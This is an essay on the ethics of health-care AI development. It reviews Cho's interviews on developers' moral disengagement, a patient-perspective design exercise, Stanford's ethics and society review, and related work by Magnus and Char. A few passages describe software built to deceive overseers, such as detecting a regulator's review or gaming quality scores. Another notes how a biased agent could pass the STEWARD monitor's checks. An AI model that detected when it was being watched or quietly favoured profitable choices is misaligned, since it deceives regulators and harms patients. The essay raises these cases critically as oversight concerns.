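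The full analysis appeared in 2024 as *Moral Engagement and Disengagement in Health Care AI Development*, which the Greenwall Foundation lists among the papers from Cho's grant. Seventy percent of the developers made at least one morally engaged statement. Most of those statements showed only that the speaker had noticed a moral issue, and fewer showed the speaker accepting responsibility or describing a chance to act. Noticing is the first of four steps in the model of ethical decisions that the team used in 2022, followed by judgment, intention and action.

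The disengagement labels are less convincing because they apply whether or not the developer is right. Some tools probably are safer than a tired doctor's guess, and Congress relied on something close to "ML doesn't make decisions" when it exempted software whose recommendations a clinician can independently review. The participant numbers also appear to match across the two papers. If they do, the developer quoted under "status quo is worse" for calling gut decisions "more scary" than a computer's was also on a team that gave up performance for transparency. Nichol and colleagues report almost no overlap between the engaged and disengaged groups and don't claim to have identified a psychological process, but one sentence from an interview is a poor guide to how someone behaves at work.

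"The phrase I heard the most often was 'at the end of the day,'" Cho told Stanford Medicine Magazine. Developers would shrug and say that this was a business, or that they were low-level data scientists and it wasn't their problem. In the transcripts, though, two of the speakers sound more like people with little power than people who don't care. One, who used the phrase, had just said that the purpose of the work was to help people, and found it "a fine line to walk every day" because the company's customers were other businesses. Another said that "a company's gonna do what a company's gonna do" after explaining that neither the speaker nor the company supported such misuse.

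### Why codes of ethics change little

Professional bodies have tried to influence developers with codes of ethics, but there is little evidence that this works. Nichol and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants considered the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society for computer scientists, while making design decisions. Considering the code had "no observed effect" compared with a control group. The experiment tested a brief reminder of the code rather than years of training in it, but other research the team reviewed also rarely found that codes improved conduct.

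One explanation is that developers don't connect the principles with their work. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020), in *This is Just a Prototype*, found that developers felt most responsible for fixing bugs and meeting project goals. The developers raised ethical concerns as the interviews went on, but considered them irrelevant during development. Researchers call this failure of stated ethical principles to change everyday design decisions the principles-to-practice gap.

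Medicine has the same gap, as den Braven and colleagues point out, but more ways to close it. Doctors spend years learning to put patients first, and one who seriously violates the profession's rules can lose the license to practice. Most software developers have no license, so a professional code for them has to rely on persuasion, often when they are under pressure to meet an employer's deadline.

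### Imagining oneself as the patient

Den Braven and colleagues tried to get developers to think about patients without lecturing them on ethics. They divided 20 developers into five groups of four, and each group spent 90 minutes in an online session that Sankar and Cho led. The developers wrote ideas on virtual sticky notes and arranged them into a plan. All three tasks concerned people with prediabetes, many of whom go on to develop diabetes:

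1. Design a machine learning research project on the problem.
2. Design a tool that a health system could use to address it.
3. Design the same tool, but imagine that the health system employs you and also provides your own medical care.

The researchers sorted the 370 notes into five categories. A note could belong to more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Subject of the note | Research project | Health system's tool | Tool for one's own health system |
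|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | 68.0% | 67.4% | 22.8% |
| Data work | 40.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% |
| Implementation | 7.2% | 18.8% | 21.5% |
| Stakeholders | 3.9% | 15.9% | 65.8% |
| Social and ethical issues | 3.3% | 7.2% | 29.1% |

During the research task, 12 of the 20 developers talked about patients as sources of data. Developers paid little attention to data quality in this task and mentioned the IRB as something that might restrict access to datasets. Only one developer took a patient's point of view in either of the first two tasks, but ten did so in the third. Speaking as patients, they asked what their doctors would think of the tool and whether it would make them wait longer. One admitted to forgetting "some human aspects" after a couple of months of working on a problem.

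It is hard to tell how much of this came from the developers imagining themselves as patients. Every group did the tasks in the same order, and the share of notes about stakeholders had already quadrupled between the first two tasks, before anyone mentioned the developers' own care. By the third task, the groups had also written down the technical steps twice and may not have bothered to repeat them, which would raise the share of everything else. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of notes on social and ethical issues also rose. Going by the percentages, it went from about 10 in the second task to about 23 in the third, even though the total number of notes fell from 138 to 79.

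A control group that repeated the second task without the new instruction would have helped separate the effect of the prompt from that of practice. The statistical tests also treat notes as independent, although people in the same group were responding to one another, so the very small p-values are weaker evidence than they appear. And a prompt to imagine being a patient will naturally produce notes about patients, whether or not anyone would build a different tool as a result.

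The setting was artificial in other ways. The developers had not worked together before and had no budget to meet or manager to satisfy. The researchers also did not follow up with them at their jobs. Cho told Stanford Medicine Magazine that the participants "actually switched their entire perspective", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. She hopes to repeat the exercise in a workplace with software the developers are building, which would be a much better test.

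Developers may also find it harder to imagine the problems of patients unlike themselves. A developer with a good job and employer health insurance may imagine long waits and poor privacy more easily than the troubles of a patient on Medicaid. One participant saw this risk and promised extra attention to "populations that are not similar to me". Another remarked that developers who differ biologically from most patients in the data have more reason to make the model work for people like themselves. That is true, but it does little for patients who resemble nobody on the team. The study did not test the obvious alternative of asking developers to imagine how a different person would feel.

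### What training leaves untouched

Even if the exercise works perfectly, the developer goes back to the same company. The customer may still want to avoid a readmission penalty or find patients who will be expensive, and the manager still has a product to ship. Training also doesn't address David Magnus's worry that a company could bias an algorithm on purpose. *Excuses, excuses*, an article on the professional identity of AI developers, makes a related criticism of a market in which developers are central to the business but have little standing as moral agents. An employer that wants developers to feel responsible would have to let them act on that sense of responsibility.

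Cho accepts much of this. She told Stanford Medicine Magazine that developers can hardly take all the blame for what others do with a product after its release, and that the companies and health systems using the tools must also take responsibility. In a 2022 paper from her team, Nichol and colleagues warned that conflicts of interest are inherent in corporate settings and in products that aim to make health care more efficient. They thought their findings supported technology companies' argument that government should write the rules, and they shared other scholars' doubts about whether AI companies can judge themselves critically.

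In the 2026 paper, by contrast, Den Braven and colleagues see a need to rely more on developers' self-regulation, noting that the federal government has rolled back recent policies on responsible AI. This makes sense as a response to weak regulation, but it fits poorly with the earlier finding that many developers don't think the responsibility is theirs.

There is still a good case for some self-regulation. Developers make many of the important choices long before an outsider sees the product, and a regulator could not observe every one. Developers who consider patients when making those choices can prevent harms that would be expensive to fix later. The case for relying on self-regulation alone is much weaker, because it asks employees to protect patients at their employer's expense and gives them no rule to cite when the employer objects.

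Outside rules could provide that support. Nichol and colleagues suggest standardizing key parts of model evaluation, such as performance metrics. If every company had to report how often its tool misses illness in each group of patients, an engineer who wanted to run that analysis would no longer have to persuade a manager that it was worth the delay.

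## How her position compares with those of David Magnus and Danton Char

Outside rules would also help guard against companies that deliberately build bias into their software, a danger that Cho's interviews with developers were unlikely to uncover. David Magnus, then director of the Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics, raised this danger in a March 2018 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He wrote it with Danton Char, a Stanford anesthesiologist who studies the ethics of machine learning, and Nigam Shah, a Stanford specialist in medical data. Cho was not an author, and her team's interviews began sixteen months later.

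### Bias by accident and bias on purpose

Char, Shah and Magnus (2018), in *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care*, begin with accidental bias. For example, predictions of heart disease in nonwhite populations based on Framingham Heart Study data overestimated some risks and underestimated others. Software can also learn from doctors' decisions as if they were facts about disease. If doctors always withdraw care from extremely premature babies, all those babies die, and a program trained on their records may predict that extreme prematurity is always fatal. That prediction gives doctors a reason to keep withdrawing care, so later records can't show whether any of these babies would have survived with treatment.

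The article's examples of deliberate deception come from outside medicine. Uber's Greyball software predicted which riders might be undercover law-enforcement officers, so the company could get around local regulations. Volkswagen's software reduced a car's nitrogen oxide emissions during tests. Char and colleagues warn that clinical software could similarly raise a hospital's quality scores without improving care, or detect when a regulator was reviewing it. It could also recommend drugs in which its developer had a stake, without the doctor knowing.

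They had no medical case to cite, but one soon emerged. In January 2020 Practice Fusion, which sold electronic health record software, agreed to pay $145 million to settle US criminal and civil investigations. The company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker in return for using its software to influence doctors' prescribing. The case involved ordinary alerts rather than machine learning, but it closely resembles what the article describes.

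Magnus told The Stanford Daily, "The thing I'm most worried about is intentional bias built into the algorithm." His example was an algorithm that allocates intensive care beds by patients' insurance status. He added that even a not-for-profit hospital is under pressure over costs, which suggests that the buyer's interests can be as much of a problem as the developer's.

Cho's interviews describe a different way harm can arise, in which developers foresee a problem and leave it to someone else, without anyone having to intend the result. Her findings don't count against Magnus's worry, though, because few people would tell bioethicists in an interview that they had rigged software. Some products in her team's catalogue don't fit either description. Their sellers openly advertised predictions of which patients would be expensive, and a hospital could use those predictions to ration care without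 anyone hiding anything in the code.

Their positions come closest to conflicting on the role of doctors. Char and colleagues want doctors to learn how these systems work and what their limits are, and Magnus told The Stanford Daily that future physicians will have to "learn some computer science." Shah told the newspaper that decisions still belong to the doctor and the patient, who should interpret an algorithm's output like a laboratory result. When developers told Cho's team something similar, the team classified it as moral disengagement, under the label "ML doesn't make decisions".

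A doctor who insists on making the final decision is accepting responsibility for it, while a developer who leaves it to the doctor may be avoiding responsibility. Shah belonged partly to both groups, since he was helping to lead a pilot of a Stanford algorithm that predicts which patients need a palliative care consultation. In Hannon's *Researchers say use of artificial intelligence in medicine raises ethical questions* (2018), Magnus praises that pilot because doctors and designers worked closely on it. Most hospitals that buy a finished product have no such contact with the people who built it.

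### Looking for ethical questions at each stage

Two years later, in *Identifying Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning Healthcare Applications*, Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner (2020) published a method for finding ethical problems before they cause harm. They complain that people had been identifying these problems in a "reactive, ad hoc, and fragmented" way, and propose following a tool from its conception to its use in patient care and asking what could go wrong at each stage.

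| Stage | What to examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | The tool's purpose and who gains from it | Developers' stock holdings and other financial interests |
| Development | The source and ownership of the training data | Insurance premiums and patients' payments helped fund the records behind a commercial tool |
| Calibration | The errors that the designers accept | Missing more sick patients in return for fewer false alarms |
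| Implementation, evaluation and oversight | Whether the tool still works and how people use it | Managers use a mortality predictor to hold down costs |

The method is useful at the calibration stage, for example, when a tool's designers choose how to balance missed patients against false alarms and how often the tool should decline to give an answer. A tool can look accurate because it rejects difficult cases, so Char and colleagues want it to be equally accurate for different groups of patients and to give each group a usable answer equally often.

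The framework requires less of doctors than the 2018 article did. Doctors and patients don't need to understand a model's inner workings in detail, as long as developers state its purpose, disclose their interests and make it possible to audit the design, data and testing. That puts more of the burden on developers, as Cho's work does. But Char and colleagues leave open who should be responsible for what. Many of the developers Cho's team interviewed could name plenty of harms but went wrong on the question of who was responsible for them. A team could work through all the stages, write down all the risks, and still have each member conclude that someone else should deal with them.

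Michael Abràmoff has a commercial interest in the subject. The article discloses that he has patents related to its topic and is the founder and chief executive of Digital Diagnostics. The company makes software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation. One passage argues that people who judge a machine's error more harshly than an equally likely and equally harmful human error are showing "a pro-human or anti-machine bias". The argument is reasonable, but a company that sells autonomous diagnosis would benefit if regulators accepted it.

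Skorburg (2020), in *What Counts as “Clinical Data” in Machine Learning Healthcare Applications?*, criticizes the framework for assuming that these tools mostly use standard clinical information, to which familiar medical ethics applies. He points to the growing use of data from phones, watches and social media, much of which lacks the legal protection given to a patient's chart. In Australia, reporters revealed that advertisers on social media could tell when teenagers felt "worthless" and target them at that moment. Asking whether the training data might perpetuate bias would not reveal that danger. Skorburg also quotes a 2018 paper, co-written by Martinez-Martin and Cho, on using data from personal devices to track mental health. Cho was therefore studying such data before the framework appeared, although this doesn't show that she shares his criticism.

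Char, Abramoff and Feudtner describe their framework as "Valuable, Even Necessary, but Never Comprehensive" in the full title of their reply, *A Framework to Evaluate Ethical Considerations with ML-HCA Applications*. They warn that a failure to anticipate ethical problems has already set back other promising treatments, such as stem-cell therapies. They had also acknowledged in their original article that the framework was incomplete. This answers only part of Skorburg's objection, because he also thinks the framework's existing questions are too broad or too narrow to catch the problems he describes.

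### Holding back the grant

Magnus has also helped to build an institution that makes researchers deal with such questions. Ethics and society review (ESR) is a Stanford process that makes research funding depend on researchers addressing risks to society, which IRBs do not review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, a paper with Magnus as a co-author, describe how it worked in its first year, when it covered grants from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI:

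1. Researchers submit a short statement with their grant proposal. It describes the risks to society, to groups within it and to other countries, and explains how the project's design will reduce them.
2. The institute chooses the projects it wants to fund on their merits and sends them to the ESR panel.
3. At least two panelists from different fields read each proposal, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The researchers see the comments but not the ratings.
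4. If the panel is worried, the researchers must respond, often by committing to specific changes. The institute releases the money when the process is complete.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked for a response from the researchers on all six large projects and on 10 of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 smaller projects, panelists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

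In a survey covering 23 of the smaller projects, 58 percent of respondents said the process had influenced their design. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. All respondents were willing to go through the process again, although 37 percent of those whose projects had passed without a further response would do so only if required.

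These figures show that researchers will tolerate the process, but they are weaker evidence that it makes research safer. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that some people had applied for the grants because of the ethics review. Only four of the 16 people interviewed could name a concrete change to their project, including one who was rethinking the whole project around privacy.

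Some of the commitments the panel accepted were also modest. One team wanted to develop sensors that measure stress at work, which an employer could use to monitor staff. After discussions with the panel, the researchers promised to explain the design's privacy protections in every paper they published. A company that later copied the technology could leave the protections out.

ESR nevertheless has the advantage of not depending on anyone's goodwill, unlike the exercise in which Cho's team asked developers to imagine themselves as patients. One engineer said they spent two hours thinking of bad uses for their team's technology because "we don't want to be embarrassed" in front of the panel. ESR also comes before most of the choices about data and outcomes that an IRB tends to see too late, if at all, though one researcher who had already collected the data said it was too late to act on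 the panel's concerns.

The process has since grown, covering more than 160 proposals by November 2024, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation. Magnus signed the letter as a co-chair of ESR. Reviews had identified bias as a risk in 80 percent of the AI institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 percent. Cho's frequent co-author Martinez-Martin served on the panel in 2021–22.

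But ESR gets its power from grant money. Most of the organizations in Cho's product catalogue were software companies, which don't need a Stanford grant to build a prediction tool. ESR could influence an academic project that later becomes a product, but Cho's questions about what developers will do without such pressure still matter for tools that begin inside a company.

### Three replies to one proposal

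In 2022, Stanford scholars wrote three replies to McCradden and colleagues' plan for putting clinical machine learning through research ethics review. Char wrote one, Cho and Martinez-Martin wrote another, and three of Magnus's ESR colleagues wrote the third. Magnus did not write any of them.

Char's reply, *Challenges of Local Ethics Review in a Global Healthcare AI Market*, is about the difficulty a hospital's own committee faces in reviewing a product sold around the world. A committee in Ohio can check how a tool performs on Ohio patients, but the company may have trained it on records from another country and sold it to hundreds of other hospitals. If the committee demands changes, the company can decline and sell to a less demanding customer. A small hospital may have no one qualified to do the review.

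American oversight still relies on local review. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued recommendations for using AI in medical care. The burden of complying falls largely on individual facilities, according to the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026).

Levi and colleagues praise the plan's later stages, in which researchers test a tool on current patients, but doubt that IRBs could adapt as easily as the plan implies. They want more attention to the earliest work inside companies, to why a company or university would adopt the plan, and to effects on society. One of their examples is an organization that buys an algorithm to assist its experts and then comes under financial pressure to replace them with it. A clinical trial of the algorithm as an assistant would not show what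 happens after it replaces the experts.

Martinez-Martin and Cho focus on the evidence itself, asking whether evidence-based medicine can secure representation and fairness. This overlaps with Levi and colleagues' concern about training data that leave out the communities a tool will affect. Their position doesn't conflict with Char's or with that of Levi and colleagues, because a tool could meet one standard and fail another. If a trial found that a program predicted surgical complications equally well for every group of patients, that would largely satisfy Martinez-Martin and Cho, but an insurer could still use the predictions to deny coverage, as Levi and colleagues fear. A hospital abroad could also buy the program without checking whether the trial's results held for its own patients.

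### Joint work and Stanford's current projects

In 2018, the three scholars and Sandra Soo-Jin Lee published *Anticipating uncertainty and irrevocable decisions*, a study of clinicians' views on whole-genome sequencing for critically ill children with heart disease. The title refers to a problem that recurs in that year's article on machine learning: doctors may use an uncertain prediction to make an irreversible decision.

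In an earlier survey, Cho, Magnus and others asked 1,095 US adults about research on usual medical practices. According to HealthDay (2015), 97 percent agreed that health systems should assess standard therapies, but most also wanted researchers to ask their permission before including them in such studies. The survey did not concern software, but it suggests that patients might welcome tests of a hospital's prediction tools and still object if the hospital ran the tests without asking, even if it could legally call the work quality improvement.

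Cho and Magnus also co-wrote *Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence* (Trotsyuk, Waeiss and colleagues, 2024). The project grew out of an ESR case. Researchers who wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realized that someone could use their tool to design poisons. They consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked ESR for help, Stanford HAI recounts. The resulting framework includes ways to stop a project when its risks outweigh its benefits, according to Hadly in an article for Stanford HAI. Magnus joined Cho in the 2023 call for stronger regulation, which suggests that he shares her view that voluntary ethics is not enough.

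Char has continued to work on what hospitals owe their patients. In 2025 he, Michelle Mello and Sonnet Xu published an article in *JAMA* on the obligation to tell patients about the use of AI tools. Mello, a Stanford professor of law and medicine, co-leads the university's Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for AI, according to KFF's *Guardrails for AI in Health Care* (2026).

Another Stanford team is trying to automate part of the oversight with STEWARD, an AI agent that checks the recommendations of other AI agents in heart care. The team has $14.9 million from a federal health research agency, and its partners include OpenAI, according to Vuong (2026), in *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare*. STEWARD compares the patient's information and the recommendation with clinical trial data or, if there are none, with past decisions and guidelines. It then checks details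 such as doses and drug interactions, and finally evaluates the other agent's reasoning. The team still has to run clinical studies and work with the FDA before hospitals can use it.

Euan Ashley, one of the project's leaders, told Vuong that a patient may have several correct treatments, so STEWARD focuses on detecting the wrong ones. That could prevent many dangerous mistakes. But if a company designed its agent to choose the most profitable of several acceptable drugs, each recommendation could pass the check, and the bias that worries Magnus would be visible only across many patients.
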